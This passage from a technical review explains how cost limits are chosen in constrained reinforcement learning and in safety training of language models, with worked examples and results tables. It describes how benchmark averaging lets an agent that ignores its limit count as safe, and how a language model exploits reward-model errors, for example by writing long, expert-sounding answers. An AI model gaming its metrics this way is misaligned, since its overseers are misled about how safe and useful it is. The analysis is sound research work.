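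Choosing at random between trained policies can't meet a limit stricter than the strictest one used in training, and it may earn less than the best policy for a limit in between. With policies trained at limits of 2 and 5, the delivery robot could meet a limit of 3 by following the first policy on two-thirds of its trips and the second on the rest. It would earn 6.27, whereas always taking route B would also meet the limit and earn 8. CCPO can find route B because it solves for each new limit separately.

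### A bound on violations between trained limits

Yao and colleagues also bound the violation at limits where no agent collected data. With a chosen level of confidence, the policy for limit d satisfies

C(π) − d ≤ k · B(p) · σK√M / N^β(p).

Here N is the number of limits used to collect data, k depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95 per cent), and K is the largest possible entry of ψ. The bound holds because the algorithm keeps the estimated cost within the limit, so the true cost can exceed the limit by at most the estimation error.

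The remaining terms come from assuming that the values of the best policy at each limit split exactly into ψ and z, and that each entry of z is a polynomial of degree p in the limit, apart from random errors of size σ. The limits used for data collection must also divide the range evenly. B and β depend on p, and β grows with p, so a more flexible model benefits more from each additional limit.

A polynomial is smooth, but the best behaviour can change abruptly with the limit. The delivery robot's share of trips on route B rises steadily to 100 per cent at a limit of 3 and then starts to fall. Data from three limits determine at most a quadratic, which would round off that peak. The random errors would have to account for the difference, which isn't random. The bound also has no term for how well the final network reproduces the solutions, and it can be small only if every limit in the range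 is feasible.

A designer can't calculate the bound for a new task, because σ describes the best policies at limits she hasn't tried. The bound still gives her a reason to space the training limits evenly and to add more if evaluation shows violations between the existing ones.

### Offline methods and the DSRL benchmark

Much of the later work uses DSRL, a public collection of recorded runs. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that it covers 38 tasks. The runs come from three families of simulators: SafetyGym, BulletSafetyGym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. Researchers usually evaluate a method at three cost limits per task (20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGym, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two), divide each cost by its limit and average the results. An average below 1 counts as safe.

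Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended CDT for this benchmark in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RCDT, adds three things to the training objective: more weight on recorded runs with high reward and low cost, a preference for actions with a high estimated value, and a penalty on estimated cost. The penalty rises when the estimated cost is above a reference level and falls when it is below. The designer has to set that level for each dataset before training, so it influences what the policy learns, even though the trained policy still accepts other limits.

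The next table gives the average reward and cost for each family. CDT and RCDT each used one policy for all three limits. Bai and colleagues trained separate policies for each limit with TraC, which sorts recorded runs into desirable and undesirable ones, and with FISOR, which looks for regions where the agent can stay safe.

| Simulators | Tasks | RCDT | CDT | TraC | FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
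| SafetyGym | 17 | 0.59, 0.95 | 0.55, 1.09 | 0.46, 0.93 | 0.42, 3.81 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 0.63, 0.68 | 0.61, 0.77 | 0.61, 0.56 | 0.39, 0.03 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.40, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.54 | 0.36, 0.08 |

RCDT had the highest average reward of the four in every family, so accepting many limits doesn't have to reduce performance. RCDT is less clearly the safest choice, because its average cost exceeded the limit on 5 of the 34 tasks, compared with 11 for CDT and 4 for TraC. On one car task, its average cost was nearly two and a half times the limit. The table omits the benchmark's four Button tasks.

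### Passing the benchmark while ignoring the limit

Averaging over three limits creates a more serious problem. Suppose an agent has a cost of 27 whatever limit the user enters. Dividing 27 by the limits of 20, 40 and 80 gives 1.35, 0.68 and 0.34. The average is 0.79, which is below 1, so the agent counts as safe. Any constant cost up to about 34 would pass, although the strictest limit is 20.

This may have happened with CDT on PointGoal1, where it has an average cost of 0.78 in Bai and colleagues' results and so counts as safe. Haroon and Fleming (2026) tested CDT on the same task in *Certified Safety Curation*, with a single limit of 25. It exceeded the limit there and on all seven of the other Goal and Button tasks, and a stricter target didn't help, even at a fifth of the limit. The two groups may have trained CDT differently, but their results are compatible if the agent barely responds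 to the target it is given. Yao and colleagues' measure is better in this respect, because a low cost at a loose limit can't cancel a violation at a strict one.

The training data seem to be a large part of the problem. When Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on a selection of mostly safe runs, it became safe. When Bai and colleagues removed the 40 per cent of runs with the highest rewards from a HalfCheetah dataset, CDT's cost rose from 0.04 to 1.64 times the limit. RCDT's cost rose from 0.08 to 0.75 times the limit, so it remained within the limit.

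Bai and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this sensitivity. They bound the gap between the targets a user enters and the results she gets by a constant times

ε(1/α + 2)H²,

where H is the number of steps, ε is the probability that a step doesn't go as a deterministic model predicts, and α is the share of recorded runs that achieved exactly the requested reward and cost. The theorem states the bound for costs that fall short of the target, but the same steps in the proof appear to cover costs above it, which matter more for safety.

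If only one run in a hundred matches the request, 1/α is 100, and a small amount of randomness can have a large effect. If no run matches it, the theorem doesn't apply. Users most want a high reward at a very low cost, and that combination is often the rarest in the data.

### Choosing from a visible frontier

A threshold-conditioned policy lets the designer see the trade-off between reward and cost before choosing a limit. Following Yao and colleagues' evaluation plan, she would run the policy at 13 limits for 50 episodes each and plot the average reward and cost, which takes 650 episodes and no further training. The resulting curve shows what this policy can do, but a better policy might earn more reward at the same cost.

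If a designer has to use recorded data because experiments are dangerous, running the agent at loose limits may also be too dangerous. Before training anything, she can still plot the reward and cost of every recorded run to see the highest reward reached at each level of cost. Liu and colleagues warn that a few lucky runs can make these rewards look higher than any policy could reliably achieve.

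To choose a point on the plot, she again has to decide how much reward a unit of cost is worth, unless the plot has a sharp corner like the delivery robot's. But she can now compare concrete options, such as 5 collisions with 80 deliveries or 8 collisions with 90, which many people will find easier than setting that value in advance.

An adjustable input also makes it easy to change the limit later. An operator who is behind schedule can loosen it in a moment, without retraining the agent or asking anyone to review it. The designer should therefore decide which range of inputs to allow, and that is again a choice of threshold. (Some methods adjust the limit automatically during a run.)

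### Limits below the feasible range

The delivery robot's user can enter a limit of 0.5 as easily as 2. In CCPO, the convex problem has no solution for a limit of 0.5, but this can be detected only during training, and the finished network returns action probabilities for any number. CDT is never trained on a target below the lowest recorded cost, because its relabelled runs start there. With either method, the robot probably takes route C at a cost of 1, and the user isn't told that her limit was impossible.

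A plot of actual cost against the entered limit can reveal the problem. For the robot, the actual cost would stay at 1 for every limit below 1. Limits in such a flat range may be infeasible, or the policy may just have learned too little about strict limits. Either way, the operator shouldn't rely on settings in that range.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) proposes a method that can directly check whether a limit is feasible. It estimates the lowest expected cost that any policy could achieve from each state, ignoring reward. If this cost is higher than the limit at the start of a run, the limit is infeasible, and a program could report this before the agent moves. The delivery robot's limit of 0.5 would fail the check. During a run, the method allows only actions from which some policy could still finish within the remaining budget, so one trained policy can work with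 any budget.

The check depends on an estimate from recorded data, and if that estimate is too low, an infeasible limit will pass. The restriction on actions can also reduce reward, because it applies to each action separately. With a limit of 2, it would rule out route B, so the robot could not mix B and C.

Haroon and Fleming's method gives a warning about the data instead. It ranks recorded runs by how safe they appear, and people check a random sample of 200 runs against the limit. The method then certifies a selection of runs for training if it can show that at most a quarter of them exceed the limit. Otherwise it reports that the selection is uncertified. The chance of certifying a selection that fails this standard is at most 10 per cent. The method certified selections for 4 of 15 tasks. Agents trained on the uncertified selections still met the limit on 8 of the other 11, so a missing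 certificate doesn't mean that the limit is infeasible.

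## Thresholds estimated from data, people and conditions, 2024 to the present

Even a policy that accepts any limit needs someone to set one. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly tried to estimate the limit from readings of the environment, from people's behaviour or judgements, or from conditions during training and use. These estimates replace part of the designer's guess, but each depends on something the designer has to trust.

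### Readings of an unknown threshold

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) studies a CMDP in which the agent does not know its threshold. Its motivating examples are a self-driving car that may not know the traffic rules in a foreign country and a doctor testing a new drug who does not know the highest safe dose. After every action, the agent receives a noisy reading of the threshold along with the reward and the cost. It must estimate the true threshold from these readings while it learns the task.

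Zuo and He's algorithm, stochastic pessimistic-optimistic thresholding (SPOT), averages the readings for each state and action over a window of recent episodes. The window covers a fixed share of all episodes so far, so it grows as training continues. They chose this as a compromise between a window of fixed length, which would keep discarding useful data, and an average over the whole history, which would respond slowly to a change.

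The compromise works less well the later a change comes. If the window covers the latest half of the episodes and the true threshold drops at episode 1,000, readings from before the drop stay in the window until episode 2,000. If the drop comes at episode 10,000, they stay until episode 20,000. Zuo and He describe thresholds that change over time, but their bound on the estimation error has no term for such a change, so it seems to cover only a threshold whose average stays the same.

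SPOT does not use the estimate directly. It first adds or subtracts a margin of error, which is the smaller of H and

√(4H² ln(mSAHT/δ)/N).

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, N is the number of readings in the window for that state and action, and m, S, A and T are the numbers of constraints, states, actions and episodes. The margins all hold with probability at least 1 − δ. With one constraint, 20 states, five actions, ten steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the margin stays at its maximum of 10 until there are 77 readings and falls to 1 only after about 7,650.

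In the pessimistic setting, the agent uses the strictest threshold within the margin, which for a cost limit is the estimate minus the margin. In the optimistic setting, it uses the loosest, which is the estimate plus the margin. Zuo and He place a minimum on a utility, so their signs are reversed. The next table applies both settings to the delivery robot, assuming a true limit of 3 and an accurate estimate.

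| Margin | Pessimistic limit | Reward | Optimistic limit | Reward | Cost above the true limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | no such policy | 5.5 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 8.4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 7.25 | 3.25 | 8.1 | 0.25 |

A pessimistic margin of 1 reduces reward by 3 units. If the true limit were 6, where the frontier is flatter, the same margin would reduce reward by only 0.4. The reward lost to caution therefore depends on the slope of the frontier, which is also unknown to the agent.

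In the first row, the margin covers the whole possible range early in training, so no policy can stay strictly within the pessimistic limit. The proof of strong duality for that setting requires such a policy, so it doesn't seem to apply to the first episodes.

Zuo and He prove that the total reward lost relative to the best policy and the total violation both grow in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The averages per episode therefore shrink as 1/√T, the same rate as for a known threshold. As in the guarantees for ResPG-PD, an episode well within the limit can cancel one that breaks it. The constants are large here too. In the small problem above, with a window covering half the episodes, one term of the violation bound is about 1,400/√T per episode. After 10,000 episodes that term is 14, which is more than the largest possible violation of 10.

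Zuo and He conclude that pessimism reduces violations but also reduces reward. The reward bound is indeed larger in the pessimistic setting, but with one constraint the two violation bounds have nearly the same form. Pessimism should still reduce violations, because the agent aims for a stricter limit, but the theorems don't show by how much. They also suggest blending the two thresholds with a weight between 0 and 1, which the designer has to choose. The weight determines how strict the agent is while it is uncertain.

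SPOT also assumes that a true threshold exists and that the environment returns it with random error. These assumptions are reasonable for a road sign seen through a poor camera. In a drug trial, though, a patient's reaction shows at most whether one dose was too high, and averaging such reactions doesn't give the safe dose.

### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

People often respect limits they could not write down. A driver merging onto a highway leaves a larger gap in bad weather and a smaller one in slow, dense traffic. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), which dates from about 2020, is a way to estimate such limits from recordings of expert behaviour.

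The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the usual procedure. The algorithm trains a policy to maximise reward under the current constraint, then compares it with the experts' recorded behaviour. If the policy earns reward in ways that the experts avoided, the algorithm raises the cost of those states or actions. In a grid world, for example, the first policy may go straight to the goal. If the experts all went around some area, the algorithm forbids part of the straight path and trains again. It stops when the policy reproduces the experts' behaviour.

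Most of these methods assume that the reward is known. Without it, they couldn't distinguish whether the experts took a detour because the area is forbidden or because crossing it earns less reward. Even with a known reward, several constraints are usually consistent with the same recordings. The algorithms therefore favour constraints that forbid as few states and actions as possible or assign a cost to few of them.

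A limit on average cost adds an ambiguity between the cost function and the threshold. If every cost and the limit both double, the same policies meet the constraint, so nobody can tell the two versions apart from recordings. This is harmless as long as nobody interprets the limit as a number of collisions.

Recordings may also contain little information about the cost of options that the experts never use, which can be dangerous. Suppose an expert operator sends the delivery robot along route B on half of its trips and route C on the rest. Each row below gives a set of costs and a limit under which this is the best policy. The true costs of routes A, B and C are 8, 3 and 1, and the true limit is 2. The last two columns show what happens if roadworks close route B and the robot has to mix A and C.

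| Inferred costs of A, B and C | Inferred limit | Trips on A after B closes | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 1 | 2 | 14% | 2 |
| 16, 6, 2 | 4 | 14% | 2 |
| 100, 3, 1 | 2 | 1% | 1.07 |
| 4, 3, 1 | 2 | 33% | 3.33 |

All four explanations fit the recordings perfectly. A robot using the fourth exceeds the true limit by two-thirds as soon as conditions change, because the recordings never showed how much route A counts toward the limit.

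The limit is easier to find if the cost function is known. When the limit restricts the expert, it equals the expert's average cost. When it doesn't, the average cost is only a lower bound. For example, if an operator under a limit of 10 always chooses route A, which has a cost of 8, the recordings show only that the limit is at least 8.

Many ICRL methods choose the threshold first and then fit the cost function to it. Several early methods set the threshold to zero, while inverse soft constraint learning (2023) uses a positive value. It looks for a cost function that gives a high cost to the policies the algorithm has trained so far but keeps the experts' average cost within the threshold. The threshold then mainly sets the scale of the learned cost.

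A learned constraint can still be more useful than a learned penalty. Liu and colleagues give an example, shown here with specific numbers. Experts take a path worth 9 although another is worth 10. Either a penalty of 1.5 on the better path or a ban on it would explain their choice. In a new environment, the experts' path is worth only 8, while the other path is still worth 8.5 after the penalty. An agent that learned the penalty therefore takes the other path, but an agent that learned the ban still avoids it.

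The algorithm's uncertainty also matters, particularly when there are few recordings. The survey describes a 2024 method, confidence-aware ICRL, that takes a confidence level from the user and returns a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that level of confidence, much like SPOT's pessimistic setting. It can also help the user decide when to stop collecting recordings. But the confidence level applies to the limit the experts obeyed, which may not be the right one. If the recorded drivers habitually follow too closely, ICRL will treat their following distance as acceptable.

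### Comparing runs and labelling them safe

For some tasks, experts are unavailable or demonstrations are too expensive, but people can still judge what an agent has done. Li and colleagues, who ran the test of uniform limits on Safety Gymnasium, developed preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL) for such tasks. An annotator compares two runs, says which is safer, and labels each one safe or unsafe.

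A neural network assigns a cost to each step, and these add up to a learned cost Ĉ for the run. The probability that the annotator prefers the first run is

σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁),

where σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices. PbCRL treats a safety label as a comparison with an imaginary run that sits exactly on the annotator's limit. It gives this run a learned cost of 0, so the probability that a run is safe is σ(−Ĉ). The agent then has to keep the average learned cost at or below 0, and nobody has to state the limit as a number.

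However, comparisons and labels don't show how bad a run was. Suppose four runs have 0, 0, 0 and 100 collisions, and the limit is an average of 20. The true average is 25, which is above the limit. If a model learns costs of −2, −2, −2 and 2 for these runs, it labels all of them correctly, but its average cost is −1, so it wrongly indicates that the agent meets the limit. Li and colleagues expect this kind of error to be common, because one collision often leads to several more, which gives a few runs very high costs.

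Their remedy is a "dead zone" above the limit. During training, the model has to push the learned cost of an unsafe run above the dead zone, not just above 0. In the example, the average becomes positive once the unsafe run's learned cost exceeds 6. They prove that the dead zone raises the learned cost of every unsafe run, but not that it raises it by the right amount. The width of the dead zone affects how strict the inferred limit is. On the Goal and Push tasks, a width of 0.1 was too small, 2 made the agent overcautious, and 1 worked best.

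PbCRL first trains the cost model on stored runs, then updates it with new labels while training the agent. During this second stage, it adjusts the dead zone until the model's predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share. This share measures how often runs break the limit, but not by how much.

The next table gives the average return and true cost on six tasks. The second column shows results for an ordinary primal-dual method that receives the true cost and limit, and the fourth shows results for the Bradley–Terry model without the dead zone.

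| Task and limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Bradley–Terry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 5 | 2619, 4.82 | 2367, 4.66 | 2494, 5.58 |
| Walker2d, 5 | 3057, 4.88 | 2659, 4.62 | 2807, 4.91 |
| Humanoid, 5 | 5876, 5.03 | 5247, 4.85 | 5948, 5.89 |
| Goal, 20 | 23.50, 20.70 | 23.41, 18.50 | 24.26, 26.97 |
| Push, 35 | 4.77, 36.17 | 3.20, 34.86 | 4.09, 41.85 |
| Button, 40 | 8.96, 38.25 | 8.73, 37.51 | 9.01, 50.78 |

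PbCRL's average cost was within the limit on all six tasks. Its return was within 3 per cent of that of the method using the true cost on Goal and Button, 10 to 13 per cent lower on the running tasks, and 33 per cent lower on Push. The plain Bradley–Terry model exceeded the limit on five tasks, by 12 to 35 per cent. On Walker2d it stayed within the limit and had a higher return than PbCRL, so the dead zone isn't always an improvement.

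A cost model can recognise unsafe runs well and still set the wrong limit. On Button, the Bradley–Terry model was 82 per cent accurate, slightly better than PbCRL's 80 per cent, but its agent exceeded the limit by 27 per cent. Anyone who infers a limit from labels should therefore test the resulting agent's costs as well as the model's accuracy.

In these tests, a program rather than people generated 20,000 answers per task from the true costs and limits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes judgements free of noise and inconsistency. The program can reliably distinguish a 1,000-step run with 19 collisions from one with 21, which few people could do. The stored runs also came from an agent trained with the true cost, so they probably included many runs near the limit, where labels are most informative. The experiments show that PbCRL can recover a limit from perfect judgements,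 but not how much human error would shift the estimate.

The labels may also refer to a different kind of limit, because an annotator judges one run at a time, whereas PbCRL limits the average cost across runs. If an annotator labels every delivery trip with a cost above 2 as unsafe, an agent limited to an average of 2 can still make such trips half the time.

### Looser limits during training

The right limit can also differ between training and deployment. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) introduces problems with a strict limit for deployment and a looser one for training. It gives the example of rescue workers who will have three minutes in freezing water but can practise for 15 minutes in warmer water. In a simulator, the training limit can be as loose as the designer likes.

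In one grid-world experiment, the agent has to cross five river tiles to reach its goal, and the limit is five. Two standard algorithms, CPO and the primal-dual method PPO-Lagrangian, produced agents that never left the starting square. When training began with a looser limit and tightened it gradually, both algorithms found the path. A designer who saw only the first result might conclude that a limit of five was too strict. The apparent frontier depends on how the agent was trained, so poor results at a strict limit don't prove that the limit is unreasonable.

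Loosening the limit early in training can also make the final policy worse. In a second grid world, the limit is one river tile, and the agent can reach the goal by walking around the water. Both algorithms found this path when they trained at the strict limit throughout. With the fixed schedules for tightening the limit, they learned to cross the river and kept doing so after the limit became strict.

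Shperberg and colleagues tried three fixed schedules and a dynamic one. The dynamic schedule waits until the agent's average reward and cost have changed by no more than 10 per cent between two successive windows. If the cost is within the current limit, the schedule sets a new limit slightly below the agent's recent average cost. If the agent is stuck above the limit, the schedule adds randomness to the agent's actions instead. The dynamic schedule solved the second grid world.

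They then trained a simulated car on the Push, Goal and Button tasks for ten million steps, using the strict deployment limit for the last 5 per cent of the steps. The table shows how much higher the return was than with the strict limit throughout training, as a range across the three tasks.

| Schedule | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10–300% | 3–30% |
| Linear | 20–600% | 5–60% |
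| Cosine | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| Dynamic | 40–900% | 15–80% |

Agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian met the deployment limit under all four schedules. Agents trained with CPO often exceeded it with or without a schedule, so their gains don't show better performance within the limit. Gains as high as 900% may also reflect a very low starting return.

When training takes place in the real world, the designer may also want to limit its total cost. Under a linear schedule, the limit averages halfway between its starting and final values, so going from 15 minutes to three over 1,000 training sessions allows about 9,000 minutes in the water, if the agent keeps to each limit. Shperberg and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for CPO, with an extra term for its possible overshoot at each update. With a discount factor of 0.99 and CPO's step-size parameter at 0.01, that overshoot can be up to 1,400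 times the largest expected one-step cost advantage in any state, so the bound may not help much in planning real training.

Relaxed exploration can make a strict deployment limit easier to meet, but it doesn't help the designer decide whether that limit should be three minutes or four.

### A planning threshold that follows the policy

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) change a threshold while the agent chooses its actions. Their agent, SPOWL, has a policy and a planner. The planner compares many possible sequences of actions over the next few steps, using a world model (a set of neural networks that predict what will happen after each action).

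A planner of this kind usually rejects any sequence whose predicted cost is above a fixed threshold. Latyshev and colleagues point out that such a threshold has to be loose enough for the agent to explore but strict enough to make it safe eventually. SPOWL instead computes a threshold for each decision from the current policy. The planner simulates several sequences that follow the policy, averages their predicted returns and costs, and then looks for sequences with at least that return and at most that cost. If the average predicted cost is 4, the threshold is 4, and it drops to 0.5 if the policy later becomes safer and the average falls to 0.5.

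After planning, SPOWL makes a second comparison, between the planned action and the policy's own action. It takes the planned action only if that action's long-run value is at least as high and its long-run cost is no higher. Otherwise it follows the policy.

A relative threshold has an advantage when the world model is inaccurate. If the model predicts costs three times too high, a fixed threshold may reject every sequence. SPOWL's threshold triples along with the predictions, so the same sequences pass as would with accurate predictions. Errors that affect the planner's sequences more than the policy's do not cancel.

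But such a threshold offers little protection if the policy is unsafe. For a delivery robot that always took route A, the planning threshold would be 8 per trip. SPOWL therefore also needs an absolute limit, and it trains the policy to keep its estimated long-run cost within 0.1. Latyshev and colleagues set this limit in advance to require almost no violations. They report that SPOWL comes close to zero violations on a range of Safety Gymnasium tasks and improves significantly on methods without the adaptive parts. SPOWL automates only the planner's threshold, so the designer still has to decide how safe the policy should be.

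### Spreading a budget over a run

When the designer knows the total cost she can accept in a run, a controller can compute a limit for each step by dividing the remaining budget by the remaining steps. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.10 per step. If the cost reaches 7 after 40 steps, 3 units are left for 60 steps and the limit falls to 0.05. A projection shield can enforce the limit by replacing any action whose predicted cost exceeds it with the closest action that stays within it.

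The Constrained Decision Transformer and the method of Castellano and colleagues also track the remaining budget, but they let the policy decide when to use it. An even split fixes this in advance. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 10 for five trips and must choose one route per trip.

| Trip | Budget left | Allowance | Route | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | C | 1 | 2 |
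| 2 | 9 | 2.25 | C | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.67 | C | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 3.5 | B | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | B | 3 | 8 |

The total reward is 22, the most that any five single routes can earn within the budget. But the rule always leaves the trips that use the most budget until last. If the first two parcels were urgent, the robot would do better to take route B straight away. Similarly, a robot that has to cross a crowded square in its first ten steps may need most of its budget there, but the even split allows it only a tenth for those steps.

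If the cost of every step stays within its allowance, the total stays within the budget. However, a shield can usually check only the expected cost, so the actual cost may exceed the allowance. For example, if a collision costs 1, an allowance of 0.05 per step permits an action with a 5 per cent chance of a collision, but one collision uses up 20 steps' allowance. Once the budget is used up, the allowance is zero and there may be no permitted action, so the designer also needs a fallback, such as stopping the robot.

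A sudden change in the allowance can make the robot's behaviour jerky. Limiting how fast the allowance may change reduces this problem but can cause the agent to exceed its budget. In the first example, suppose the allowance is 0.10 after 40 steps and may fall by only 0.001 per step. If the agent uses all of each step's allowance, the remaining 3 units run out after 38 steps, with 22 still to go. It is safer to limit only how fast the allowance can rise and let it fall immediately.

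## Thresholds in the training of language models, 2023 to the present

Researchers who train language models under constraints usually set the threshold on a score from another network trained on people's judgements, because the harm in an answer can't be counted directly. The score has no natural unit, so a designer can't easily tell what a limit of 0 or −3 permits. Li and colleagues also used safety judgements to learn a robot's cost function, but they could check it against a true count of collisions.

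### Helpfulness as reward, harmlessness as constraint

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the model is the policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, called the reference model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. The language model then trains to maximise

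E[r] − β · KL,

where r is the reward model's score for a complete answer. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β is the price of moving.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, since a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. This conflict is not visible in a single score, and Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two qualities in *Safe RLHF*. Their annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. They then ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The annotators agreed with each other on 69 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 67 per cent of safety judgements, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

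The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a separate cost model. An imaginary answer exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful has a cost of 0, a device that Li and colleagues later also used for robots. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. They use d for an offset with the opposite sign from the limit. If d is the limit, as it has been so far, it was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. The multiplier rises and falls as in other primal-dual methods, except that each update changes it by a percentage, so it never reaches zero.

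The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, over several rounds. Each round used new answers, labels, and reward and cost models, and from the second round the researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Annotators flagged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers as harmful, but 2.45 per cent of the final model's. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the final model's answer to the original's about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness.

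These results are good evidence for the whole procedure on a small model from 2023, but little evidence about the threshold, because the limit changed from 0 to −3 at the same time as the prompts, the data and the cost model.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still performed worse than the adjustable multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier should do equally well here, because the KL penalty ensures that each weight has only one best policy. The right value may not have been among the seven, or changing the weight during training may itself have helped.

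### What a limit of −3 permits

The cost model estimates the probability that a single answer is harmful as σ(c), where c is the answer's cost. That probability is 50 per cent at a cost of 0 and about 5 per cent at −3. If these estimates are accurate, about one in twenty answers with a cost of −3 would be harmful.

An average cost of −3 does not ensure that every answer is harmless. Nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6 also average −3, and the cost model gives the tenth a probability of almost 1 of being harmful. Training can also reduce the average by lowering the cost of harmless answers further, say from −4 to −6, without preventing any harm.

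The same limit can also be stricter in one round than in another. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model for each round, and in the second and third rounds they added a small penalty on large scores, which tends to shrink all of them. If a new cost model's scores were half as large as the old one's, a limit of −3 would correspond to −6 on the old scale. They kept the limit at −3 for two rounds, but its strictness may have changed.

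### Limits where a higher score stops helping

The reward model is also reliable only within a limited range. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its labels. The paper studied how optimising a language model too hard against the second reward model can make its answers worse by the gold standard. The language model learns to exploit the second model's errors, for example by writing long answers that sound expert.

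In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) limit the reward model's score to the point beyond which higher scores go with worse output from the language model. They call this threshold the proxy point.

"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" (2023) studied GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the task of predicting the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's line matched the wording of the real one, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of text quality and variety stood in for human judgement. When the model trained on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, this average first rose and then fell.

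The two rewards are correlated, so the best threshold for one depends on the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore plotted the evaluation score against both rewards, fitted a smooth surface to the points, and used the reward values at its peak as the two thresholds. These thresholds worked better than those found for each reward separately.

The most successful version keeps the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while making both rewards meet their thresholds exactly. Its multipliers can become negative, which brings a reward that exceeds its threshold back down. This version and one that treats the thresholds only as minimums had the highest evaluation scores. Lowering the thresholds by 10 per cent gave faster early progress but a lower final score, and raising them by 10 per cent also gave a worse result.

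The search took ten training runs of about 128,000 steps each, and the final run brought the total to roughly 1.4 million steps. A shorter version searches within a single run of 256,000 steps. It trains the model to reach a few candidate pairs of thresholds, measures the evaluation score at each, and chooses the next pair with the Nelder–Mead method, a form of hill climbing. This version performed well with under a fifth of the steps, although some searches stopped at a local peak. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that the range of feasible pairs was small, so the first candidates may already have included a good one.

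The right value for this kind of threshold is a property of the reward model that the designer can measure, so she doesn't have to decide how much reward a unit of cost is worth. However, she needs some access to the true objective, which outside a simulation means paying people to rate answers during training. She also has to repeat the search whenever the reward model changes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) ran the search with a learned reward model in place of the simple text measures, again using a gold model to find the proxy point.

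### Solving for the multiplier before training

Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier while it trains a large network, which is expensive and can be unstable. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, found the multiplier first and then trained the model once. The KL penalty makes this possible. For any multiplier λ, the best policy is

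probability of answer y ∝ (reference probability of y) · exp((r − λc)/β),

which has the same form as the solutions in CCPO. The average cost under this policy depends only on the reference model's answers and their scores, so a program can estimate it for any λ without training anything.

In the CCPO example, the delivery robot's multiplier λ was 3 for a limit of 2. With the same starting policy and β at 1, a search over values of λ from 0 to 4 finds this multiplier in two steps. The midpoint, λ = 2, gives an average cost of 2.76, which is too high, and the next midpoint, λ = 3, gives exactly 2. For a limit of 0.5, the search would run to the top of its range, and the designer would learn before training that her limit may be infeasible.

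Huang and colleagues scored 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. Their threshold was a margin b, the minimum amount by which a trained model's average safety score (the cost with its sign reversed) had to exceed the reference model's. They tried eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4. The stored scores predicted the trained models' safety gains well, and the models nearly met their margins. As the multiplier λ rose, the models became safer and less helpful, and comparisons of the answers by GPT-4 Turbo showed the same trade-off. The close match between predicted and measured scores shows that the method finds the right multiplier, but not that the safety score is accurate, because the same cost model produced the scores in training and testing.

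Unlike an absolute limit, a margin doesn't need safety labels to fix the cost model's zero point. Comparisons between two answers to a prompt can't determine that point, because they don't change if the cost model adds the same amount to both answers. Any such shift cancels out of a margin. But a margin doesn't measure how safe the reference model was, and even a large improvement on a very unsafe model may leave many harmful answers.

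This approach removes much of the difficulty in choosing a threshold. A robot's designer needs a training run for each point on the frontier, but here the designer can predict the whole frontier from one batch of stored scores. The prediction is less reliable for strict limits, because they put most of the weight on the few lowest-cost answers in the batch. Both axes of the plot are learned scores, so the designer can see how much reward-model score she would lose but not how much users would mind.

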